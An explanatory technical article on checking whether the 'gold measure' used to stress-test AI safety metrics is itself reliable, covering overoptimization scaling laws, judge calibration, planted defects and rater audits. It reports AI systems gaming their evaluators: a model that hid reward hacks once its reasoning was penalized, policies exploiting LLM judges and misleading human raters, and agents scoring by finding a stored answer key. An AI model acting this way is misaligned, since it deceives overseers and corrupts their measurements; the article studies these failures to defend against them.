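# Validating the gold measure when it is itself a proxy

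## What a gold measure does in a stress test, and how it can be wrong

AI developers score their models for properties such as honesty, safety and correctness, and often train the models to score higher. This training tends to make the score less reliable, because the model finds ways to raise it that have little to do with the property. This effect is called Goodhart's law. To test how much optimization a safety metric can withstand, researchers deliberately optimize a model against it and check whether the model gets worse on a second, more trusted measure, called the gold measure. The gold measure is usually a proxy too, such as human raters, a panel of experts, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output). Raters have biases, and trained models have deceived LLM judges that were used as the gold measure.

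*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example of the basic problem from a Google training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well on a task without properly doing it. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like less cheating to anyone who watched only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

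Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run that fed into no production model. Talk of hacking declined, while features of the finished solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common in relative terms. In a comparable run without visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, the talk stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google could distinguish a model that had stopped mentioning hacking from one that had stopped hacking only because it also measured the solutions. That second measure was also a proxy, since a solution can have these features without being a hack.

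### The parts of the test

The *candidate metric* is the safety or quality measure under test, and someone deliberately optimizes a system against it. In Google's case, which was not a test, the amount of hacking talk in the reasoning filled this role. The *gold measure* is the more trusted measure that the tester uses to judge whether the optimization did any good; here it was the features of the solutions. Both should track the *target*, which in this case is how often the model really cheats. Testers need these two measures because they often can't observe the target directly. The *policy* is the model under training or selection, and *optimization pressure* is how hard that training or selection pushes for a high score.

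A deliberate stress test then runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting policy and a set of prompts, and score the policy's answers on both measures to get a baseline.
2. Optimize against the candidate metric alone. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling: the policy writes n answers to each prompt, and the tester keeps the one with the highest candidate score. In reinforcement learning, training shifts the policy itself toward high-scoring answers.
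3. Do this at several levels of pressure, for instance with n at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, or at regular checkpoints of a training run.
4. Score the answers at every level with the gold measure, and keep those scores out of step 2.
5. Plot both scores against the pressure.

### Where the design comes from

This design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the policy trains to score well with the reward model. Researchers had often seen policies get worse when this training went too far. Measuring the effect properly would have taken an enormous number of human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a model.

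Their gold measure was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons, a tenth of which they set aside for validation. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and used them as the candidate metrics. Finally, they optimized policies against the smaller models, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

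The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the candidate score went on climbing. Bigger candidate models gave better gold scores. So did more comparisons, though below about 2,000 of them the candidate models barely beat chance. Two simple curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

R is the gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores zero. The distance d is how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. The coefficient α sets how much gold score the policy gains as it starts to move, and β sets how quickly further movement reduces that gain.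 Both are fitted, and they differ between the two methods and with the size of the candidate model.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Gao and colleagues note that it cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000.

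In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same amount of improvement, and the same amount of damage. KL is therefore a fair measure of optimization pressure within one method, but a poor way to compare pressure between methods.

Later work has found the rise and fall in other settings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the candidate metric was a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. In a run on medical questions, candidate and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the candidate score kept rising to 72%, and the policy was worse at step 600 than at step 240. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted the peak gain as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons behind the candidate metric and a and b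 are fitted constants. For M from 600 to 300,000, this implies steeply diminishing returns to more data.

The hump is common but not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites theoretical work in which an imperfect metric can also produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, so a tester who sees no downturn has not necessarily stopped too early.

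### What the original experiment left out

The gold model in the 2022 experiment could not be wrong, because its scores were defined as the truth. The experiment measured only how badly a smaller model would imitate them. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since the setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people intend. They cite an older experiment in which human labels were the gold standard and were mistaken. A simulated robot hand trained on that feedback learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball.

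In a post accompanying the paper, leogao went further, writing that this missing mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of outer alignment, the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what people want. A reply under the post divides the difficulty into three gaps. A reward model becomes less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, it captures its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people meant, because people label what looks good to them. A stress test with a model as gold measures the first two gaps, which lie between the candidate metric and the gold measure. The third lies between the gold measure and the target, and the plot does not show it.

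*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) has the same limit. Its gold measure is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for stories on Reddit, and the candidate metrics come from the same model family and are trained on the gold model's labels. The paper makes its main result conditional on that gold model. A limited check with another judge from the same family was inconclusive, and the paper adds that even agreement would not have established quality as humans see it.

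### Splitting the gold score

Some bookkeeping makes the problem easier to handle. Put the gold measure and the target on the same scale, say 0 to 100, and call the difference between them the gold error. Then for any two points in a test:

change in gold score = change in target + change in gold error

This is true by definition and settles nothing by itself, but it defines exactly what a tester has to show before interpreting a gold gain as an improvement.

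Suppose a policy scores 60 on the target and 65 on the gold measure, which is 5 points too high. After optimization, it scores 62 on the target and 75 on the gold measure, which is now 13 points too high. The tester sees a gain of 10 points, of which 2 are real and 8 come from the increase in the gold measure's error.

How the error behaves under optimization pressure matters much more than its initial size. Random noise is the mildest case. If a rater's marks scatter by 20 points around the right value, the average over 400 independently rated answers is off by about 1 point, and more ratings shrink that further. This holds as long as nobody uses the noisy scores to select answers. Gao and colleagues worked out that when someone does, and the score is true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, the real share of any gain is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance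 of quality and noise. With equal variances, half of every point gained is noise. True quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Noise of this kind could not have produced the downturn in their gold curves, which they attribute mostly to answers that had drifted outside the range where the candidate model was reliable.

A constant bias in the gold measure doesn't affect comparisons. If raters give every answer 5 points too many both before and after optimization, the measured change is still correct. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about the metric under optimization. Adding a constant to a perfect score doesn't change how it ranks answers, so best-of-n selection still picks the right ones. The bias does matter for absolute claims. If a policy must score 70 to be released, one with a true score of 66 would wrongly pass.

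An *exploitable error* is a mistake in a measure that the policy can learn to trigger, such as extra marks for length or a confident tone. It does not cancel out when the optimized policy is compared with the starting policy, because the optimized policy triggers it more often. Even if the policy trains only on the candidate metric, it can learn to trigger errors in the gold measure if the two measures make similar mistakes.

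*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models an imperfect reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, which earns reward without adding quality. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales. A smaller λ means more optimization pressure, which can amplify the spurious feature along with true quality. Suppose a policy gives two answers to a prompt equally often, one with quality 90 and polish 0, the other with quality 60 and polish 100. The candidate metric gives quality and polish equal weight. The gold measure is better because it puts 70% of its weight on quality, but it still rewards polish.

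At λ = 10, the policy gives the polished answer about 97% of the time. The average candidate score rises from 62.5 to 79 and the average gold score from 67.5 to about 72, while average quality drops from 75 to 61. In the terms of the identity, the gold gain of roughly 4 points is a 14-point loss on the target plus an 18-point rise in gold error, which occurred even though nobody optimized the gold measure.

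A count of a measure's mistakes is therefore a weak guide to what will happen under optimization pressure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that different reward errors affect training differently, contrary to the usual assumption that all of them are harmful. Some do no damage, but even a rare error can do a lot if optimization leads the policy to it.

### Reading the result

Each measure can end higher or lower than it started, which gives four outcomes. "Up" always means better, so in the Google run less talk of hacking counts as up.

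| Candidate metric | Gold measure | What a tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | The candidate metric fails at this level of pressure, unless the gold measure has begun to underrate good answers. |
| Down | Up | The optimization did not work, so the candidate metric has not faced a stress test. The two measures disagree about whatever changed. |
| Down | Down | The optimization did not work, or training damaged the policy generally. The result says little about the candidate metric under pressure. |
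| Up | Up | The target improved, or the gold error grew, or both. The scores alone do not decide. |

The Google run belongs in the first row. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clearer case that also belongs there, on a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the candidate reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. That is a small sample, but a comparison on 320 questions before and after training leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and human raters might well have liked them better. The gold measure here was agreement with known answers, which is about as close to the target as a gold measure gets, so the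 fall is hard to blame on a flaw in the measure.

A fall on a weaker gold measure deserves more suspicion. Raters who are used to long answers may mark down a policy that has learned to be brief and correct. The gold score then falls because of a change in the raters' error rather than in the quality of the answers. Still, wrongly rejecting a sound metric is usually less harmful than wrongly accepting a bad one.

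When both scores go up, the danger is wrongful acceptance. The earlier gold score, which rose from 65 to 75, is consistent with a target that rose from 60 to 70 under a steady error of 5 points. It is also consistent with the case in which the target gained only 2 points, and with a target that fell from 60 to 55 while the gold error grew from 5 to 20. The plot looks the same in all three cases, so only evidence about the gold error can distinguish them.

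## Checking the gold measure before the optimization starts

A tester can learn a good deal about the gold error before optimization starts by using the five-step audit below. In the first step, the tester compares the gold measure with human labels, and in the second, works out how much mistakes in those labels distort the comparison. The third and fourth steps need few new labels because they use items whose correct result the tester already knows. In the fifth, the tester predicts which errors the policy is likely to find. A gold measure can pass all five steps and still fail later, since optimization may produce answers unlike any in the audit.

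### Step 1: Agreement with trusted labels

The tester takes a few hundred answers that trusted people have labeled, scores them with the gold measure and counts how often the two agree. This raw rate flatters almost any measure. Suppose experts and an LLM judge each accept 90% of answers. Two raters who accepted 90% at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 85% is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

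κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count small differences on a numerical scale as less disagreement than large ones.

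Neither statistic shows whether the measure errs by accepting bad answers or by rejecting good ones. To find out, the tester needs to know how often the measure accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones. The second rate is its *false-positive rate*, and the first minus the second is its *discrimination*. If 80% of answers are good, a judge that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its discrimination is zero.

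A model judge can grade most answers correctly and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight models graded each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it graded GPT-5.5. Yet by the paper's formula, estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy through this judge would take about four times as many human labels as grading a random sample of its answers by hand. Only 6 of the 56 pairings on the text benchmark would have saved any labels, and none would have on a benchmark with images.

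Good overall agreement can also hide poor choices among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt from broadly similar models. A GPT-5 judge scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would find acceptable. But picking the judge's highest-scored answer to each prompt captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect picking would bring over random choice. The judge found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

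Most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts drew poor answers from every model, and both the judge and the reference marked those answers low. This raises the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs it had to separate were ties.

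Easy comparisons inflate the correlation further. The data included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Adding these answers to the analysis raised the overall correlation to 0.82, but the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

A stress test depends on the same ability. The tester scores the starting policy and the optimized policy on the same prompts, so the effect of prompt difficulty on the gold score cancels when the two scores are subtracted. A weak within-prompt correlation matters less here than in best-of-n selection if it comes only from ties and random noise, which average out over many prompts.

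The tester should therefore calculate the correlation within prompts, on answers about as similar as those the stress test will compare, and report it with the share of ties. In Landesberg's data, a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4 captured about half of the possible gain. Rescaling a judge's scores to fit the reference labels raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but didn't improve the choices, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers. Asking the judge which of two answers was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised the share of the gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%, but it did worse than scoring each answer separately in a stricter best-of-four test that accounted for the extra comparisons.

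### Step 2: Errors in the trusted labels

Landesberg notes that the reference scores in that study were proxies for true quality. Most trusted labels are proxies too, and this can reverse the result of step 1.

Suppose the raters who supply the labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect gold measure disagrees with them whenever they are wrong, so it looks 90% accurate. A measure that is also right 90% of the time, but makes its mistakes independently of the raters, agrees with them on 82% of answers, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A measure that makes exactly the raters' mistakes looks 100% accurate, so an audit that checks only agreement would choose it over the perfect measure.

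The distortion is worse when the thing to detect is rare. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one, and Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derived formulas for it. Let b be the share of answers that are really bad. The gold measure flags a fraction c of the bad answers and f of the good ones, and the raters flag c′ and f′. If their errors are independent, the gold measure appears to catch this fraction of the bad answers:

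apparent catch rate = [b c c′ + (1 − b) f f′] / [b c′ + (1 − b) f′]

If 10% of answers are bad and raters are right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers, the raters correctly flag 9% of all answers and wrongly flag another 9%. A perfect gold measure then appears to miss half of the bad answers. If the measure's errors are correlated with the raters' errors, the formula needs another term. For a measure that copies the raters exactly, this term raises the apparent catch rate from 50%, the rate if the errors were independent, to 100%.

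Some label errors come from software. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimizer that automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The program that loaded the human reviewers' decisions reversed some of them. The optimizer then deleted correct compliance rules, because without those rules the agent agreed with the corrupted labels.

A tester who rechecks the answers where the gold measure and the labels disagree should also recheck a random sample of the answers where they agree. Medical statisticians call rechecking only the disagreements discrepant analysis, and most of them advise against it. It leaves shared mistakes uncorrected, so the corrections usually favor the new test. Subtil and colleagues, who cite the US Food and Drug Administration among the critics, still expected the method to do better than its rivals in some situations.

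#### Estimating errors without the truth

With three or more raters, *latent-class models* can estimate each rater's error rates without trusted labels. These models, which in this form go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, treat the truth about each answer as an unobserved variable and the ratings as noisy measurements of it. The standard version assumes that errors are independent given the truth, meaning that among answers with the same true label, one rater's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

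A simple case shows how this works, and how it fails. Take three raters who are each as accurate on good answers as on bad ones, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, a₁₂ for the first two, satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and solving them for the first rater gives

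(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees on 82% of answers, the right-hand side is 0.64. For a rater who is better than chance, p₁ is then 0.9, so we can recover the rater's accuracy from agreement alone. Now suppose raters 1 and 2 make identical mistakes while rater 3 errs independently, and all three are still 90% accurate. Raters 1 and 2 always agree, and each agrees with rater 3 on 82% of answers. The same formula now estimates an accuracy of 100% for raters 1 and 2 and 82% for rater 3, which overestimates the two raters who share mistakes and underestimates the independent one.

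Subtil and colleagues call the independence assumption questionable in many practical situations. Two diagnostic tests may depend on the same biology, or both may catch severe cases more easily than mild ones. They also cite Albert and Dodd, who found that models with different assumptions about this dependence can fit the same data equally well but give different estimates of the tests' accuracy, so a good fit is not evidence that the independence assumption holds.

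Repeated judgments by an LLM judge are far from independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, each judging every answer ten times under each of three prompts. On the more balanced of their two datasets, ten judgments of an answer by the same model carried less information than two independent ones. A standard latent-class model treats that consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 of their settings, and none of its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

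Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments. Coverage rose to about 90% on the balanced dataset, but only to 57% on the harder one. Most of the remaining misses came from judges that had no reference answer and accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The corrected model needs at least five judgments per answer, and in simulations with very high correlation it removed only a small part of the bias.

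Adding a few true labels helped more. For judges with a discrimination of about 0.16, revealing the true labels for 5% of the answers (five to seven answers) cut the error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.286 to 0.030. Zhang and Martinez chose those answers to match the true split between right and wrong, which makes the result look better than it should. The labels also didn't help classify individual answers.

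#### What a tester can still bound

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without outside calibration, judges' votes can't narrow down the true share of good answers if the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way. The judges could be producing the same pattern of votes for good and bad answers, so any share between 0% and 100% fits what the tester sees.

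Calibration against trustworthy labels brings some of the information back. Suppose it establishes that a measure accepts at least a fraction a of good answers and rejects at least a fraction r of bad ones. If the measure accepts a fraction w of all answers, the true share of good answers θ must satisfy

(w + r − 1)/r ≤ θ ≤ w/a

With a = 0.9, r = 0.8 and w = 0.7, the share of good answers lies between 62.5% and 77.8%. To be safe, a and r should be the lower ends of confidence intervals computed on a different sample from the one used for w.

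If the tester has estimates of the two acceptance rates, and not just limits on them, Choi and colleagues give a formula for a single corrected figure:

θ = (w − false-positive rate) / discrimination

If the measure accepts 90% of good answers, 20% of bad ones, and 70% of all answers, the estimated share of good answers is (0.7 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 71%. The denominator is the measure's discrimination, the difference between its acceptance rates for good and bad answers, so low discrimination magnifies every sampling error.

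Both methods assume that the error rates from the calibration sample still hold for the answers under test, but optimization can change those rates. Suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 80% over a stress test. With the old error rates, the corrected share of good answers rises from 71% to 86%. But if the policy has learned to trigger the measure's mistakes and the false-positive rate is now 50%, the true share is only 75%. A tester who calibrated only on the starting policy would report a gain of about 14 points when the real gain was about 4.

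Ranking two policies takes less information than measuring them. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, proved that a pass/fail judge ranks systems correctly if it does better than chance and has the same error rates on every system. Even a quite inaccurate judge can meet these conditions, and a system with more good answers will then always get more passes. The guarantee doesn't hold with three or more grades, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge grading from 1 to 3 gives middling answers a 3 instead of a 2 and grades everything else correctly. It gives an average of 3.0 to a policy whose answers are all middling and 2.2 to one with 40% bad and 60% excellent answers. The true averages are 2.0 and 2.2, so the judge ranks the worse policy higher. This favors a pass/fail gold measure, as long as the optimized policy doesn't trigger the measure's errors more often than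 the starting policy did.

### Step 3: Planted defects

Labeled samples show how well the gold measure works on typical answers, but they may contain few of the faults that matter most. The tester can add those faults on purpose. Gozel (2026) did this in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, before an optimization experiment on LLM judges. The gold measure was a set of 13 *hidden checks* for four small programming tasks. Hidden checks are tests of the target that are never shown to the policy or the judge.

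Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken programs. Some had precomputed answers, some suppressed their own errors, and some made mistakes at boundary values. The checks caught 15 of them and passed the correct reference programs. The one they missed sorted the user's original list, which it should have left unchanged. One check was meant to catch this fault, but its test list was already sorted, so sorting it changed nothing. The exercise also showed that only the visible tests, which the optimizer could train against, covered error handling in one task. Gozel fixed this gap before the experiment.

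Gozel also looked for a sentence in the task's specification that supported each check, and found none for two of them. One required the program to leave its input unchanged, and the other required an error for certain types of input. Checks like these can penalize a policy for not doing something it was never asked to do, which can make harmless optimization look harmful.

Both ended up in the experiment anyway, and Gozel discovered this only after the runs had finished. Rescoring every stored program without them didn't change any of the counts of programs that had fooled the judge. But it lowered the average correctness on one task from 0.68 to 0.52 in one run and from 0.67 to 0.51 in another, because the check on unchanged input had inflated the average by passing every program, good or bad.

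Finally, Gozel counted a check as useful only if some known-bad program failed it while passing all the visible tests. Twelve of the 13 qualified, and the exception was again the check on unchanged input. For a stress test, this count is more informative than the total number of checks, because a gold measure that catches only the faults the candidate metric already catches can't expose a policy that has learned to satisfy that metric.

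The same method works for human raters and LLM judges. The tester can change one fact in a correct answer, mix the result in with ordinary answers and check which raters or judges detect the error. The tester should also make equally visible but harmless edits to some correct answers, because otherwise a rater who rejects anything that looks edited would pass.

Testers should run planted items through the whole scoring system, because the fault may lie outside the judge. Wahi describes an optimizer that replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without scores, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 on every dimension. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the empty rubric. A tester who feeds in an empty rubric before optimization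 starts should get an error message, and if the system returns a score instead, it needs fixing.

Wahi also recommends canaries, which are test cases that no system can pass without cheating. In one of Wahi's systems, agents had found a stored answer key and scored 100%, when their real score was 68%. A pass on a canary reveals this kind of leak.

Testing a gold measure with planted defects has two limits. Even if the measure catches all 30 planted defects, its true miss rate could still be up to about 10% at 95% confidence. Someone also has to think of each defect first, and reinforcement learning may find one that nobody planted.

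### Step 4: Changes that shouldn't matter

An LLM judge's verdicts may depend on how its grading instructions are worded. To measure this, the tester rewords the instructions without changing their content, has the judge grade the same answers again, and counts how many verdicts change.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran this test on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe. ("Policy" in the title means the written safety rules, not a model in training.) They rewrote the rules by restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same meaning on six points, such as what the rules cover and who bears the burden of proof.

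A judge can also give different verdicts when nothing has changed. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the original rules three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts differed between those runs. GPT-5.4-mini flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, which looked like the worst result until they subtracted the 6.8% that it flipped between runs of the original rules.

Moving the exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the baseline flip rate, and more than 6% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The paper gives 9.1% as its maximum, but its results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash on restructured sentences. Averaged over the three kinds of rewrite, the excess was between 1.1% and 7.6% for the four small judges in the main experiment. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, had no excess flips.

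A judge that ignored the rules would pass this test, so the tester also needs a second rewrite that does change the content. When Weng and colleagues replaced strict rules with lenient ones, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. These real changes flipped several times as many verdicts as the cosmetic ones, which doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. The cosmetic flips are still a problem, particularly because 18% to 43% of all flips by the four small judges came from rewrites with the same meaning on cases where the human labels left no doubt.

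Irrelevant additions can have a similar effect. Adding version numbers and notes about review committees to the rules flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. One-sided flips are more serious for a stress test because they shift the average, while flips in both directions partly cancel. The simplest protection is to settle the wording of the instructions before the baseline measurement and keep it unchanged until the test ends. The tester should also run the rewording test on the exact rules the gold measure will use, because a judge's ranking can change with the rules. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four small judges under the first set of rules and the largest under a second set.

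Passing this test shows only that the judge is stable. A judge that always rates the more confident answer higher will still do so however the tester words the rules.

### Step 5: Predicted exposure

After the steps so far, the tester still doesn't know which of the gold measure's errors the policy is likely to find. Ordinary benchmarks of the policy don't help much with this. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice or political flattery. Most of the models' earlier safety scores did not predict how much they would exploit those users. Scores on one bias benchmark correlated with less exploitation in one environment and more in another. Only a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was a useful predictor, and only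 where the model had to infer what the user wanted.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made better forecasts by combining facts about the policy with facts about the judge. They define the *exposure* of a faulty pattern as

exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose each training step has 256 answers. One pattern appears in 4% of them and the judge wrongly accepts it 30% of the time, so it earns about 3.1 rewards per step. The judge wrongly accepts another pattern 90% of the time, but that pattern appears in only 0.3% of answers, so it earns about 0.7 rewards per step. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as the bigger danger, even though the policy is rewarded for the first more than four times as often.

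Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that learned to solve math problems with an LLM judge's verdict as its only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer that earlier studies had found to fool such judges. The model almost never produced these on its own (19 of 174,760 sampled answers contained one), so in most runs they first fine-tuned it on data with known amounts of each pattern.

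The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone picked the right pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's own habits alone did so in 2. Lyu and colleagues also wrote down predictions before ten further runs and got nine right. Six of those ten runs used smaller doses of only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler methods.

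Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. When exposure was twice as high, exploitation began in about half as many steps, and in the main runs no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold. The judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. In the runs on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, and the less accurate one once.

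All of the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, a meaningless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, in which case it pushes the policy about 2.6 times as hard as it would on an easy problem. A tester should therefore estimate exposure on prompts as difficult as those in the planned test. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sampled answers per starting policy and difficulty level to do this, about 5% of what a single training run generates.

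The forecast covers only the first pattern to take hold, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted even more readily took over later. It also covers only patterns the tester has thought to list. The evidence comes from one small model with planted habits, so a larger model might develop different patterns.

In these experiments the judge supplied the reward, which makes it a candidate metric in a stress test. Exposure under the candidate metric indicates which patterns will probably spread. To check the gold measure, the tester also needs its false-positive rate on those patterns, which indicates whether it will catch them. If the gold measure accepts a pattern that is likely to spread, the tester should fix or replace the measure before starting the run.

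## Human raters and expert panels as the gold measure

Human raters need the same audit as a model judge. They may approve a wrong answer that looks right if they lack time, source material or expertise. A rater with three minutes for a long answer checks one or two claims and trusts the rest. A rater who doesn't have the document an answer quotes can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Raters who don't know a field well tend to catch only its obvious errors.

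An answer's style also makes human raters less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. A policy can learn to exploit all of these weaknesses in raters.

### An experiment with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on imitations of human judgment teaches a policy to do this. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could grade the raters as well as the policy. The first used QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answer. The second task used programming problems from APPS. A program counted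 as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which are small automatic checks. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

The raters' verdicts were the gold measure, and the policies trained on cheaper candidate metrics. For the reading questions, these were two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest unit tests. A pilot study had shown that raters mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

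Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per reading question and could look at the passage. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read it, so the raters could only search it. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which answers came from the trained policy.

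| Task and candidate metric | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

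Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups, so nearly all of the gain in the gold score came from growing error in the gold measure. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up wrong more often than chance. A tester who had only the candidate and gold scores would have seen both rise.

The last column covers only questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong. Without this restriction, the false-positive rate could have risen because the trained policy failed on different questions. Wen and colleagues also found that error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three setups, so the result did not come from a few gullible raters. Raters did not put less effort into judging the trained policy's outputs either. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's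 programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

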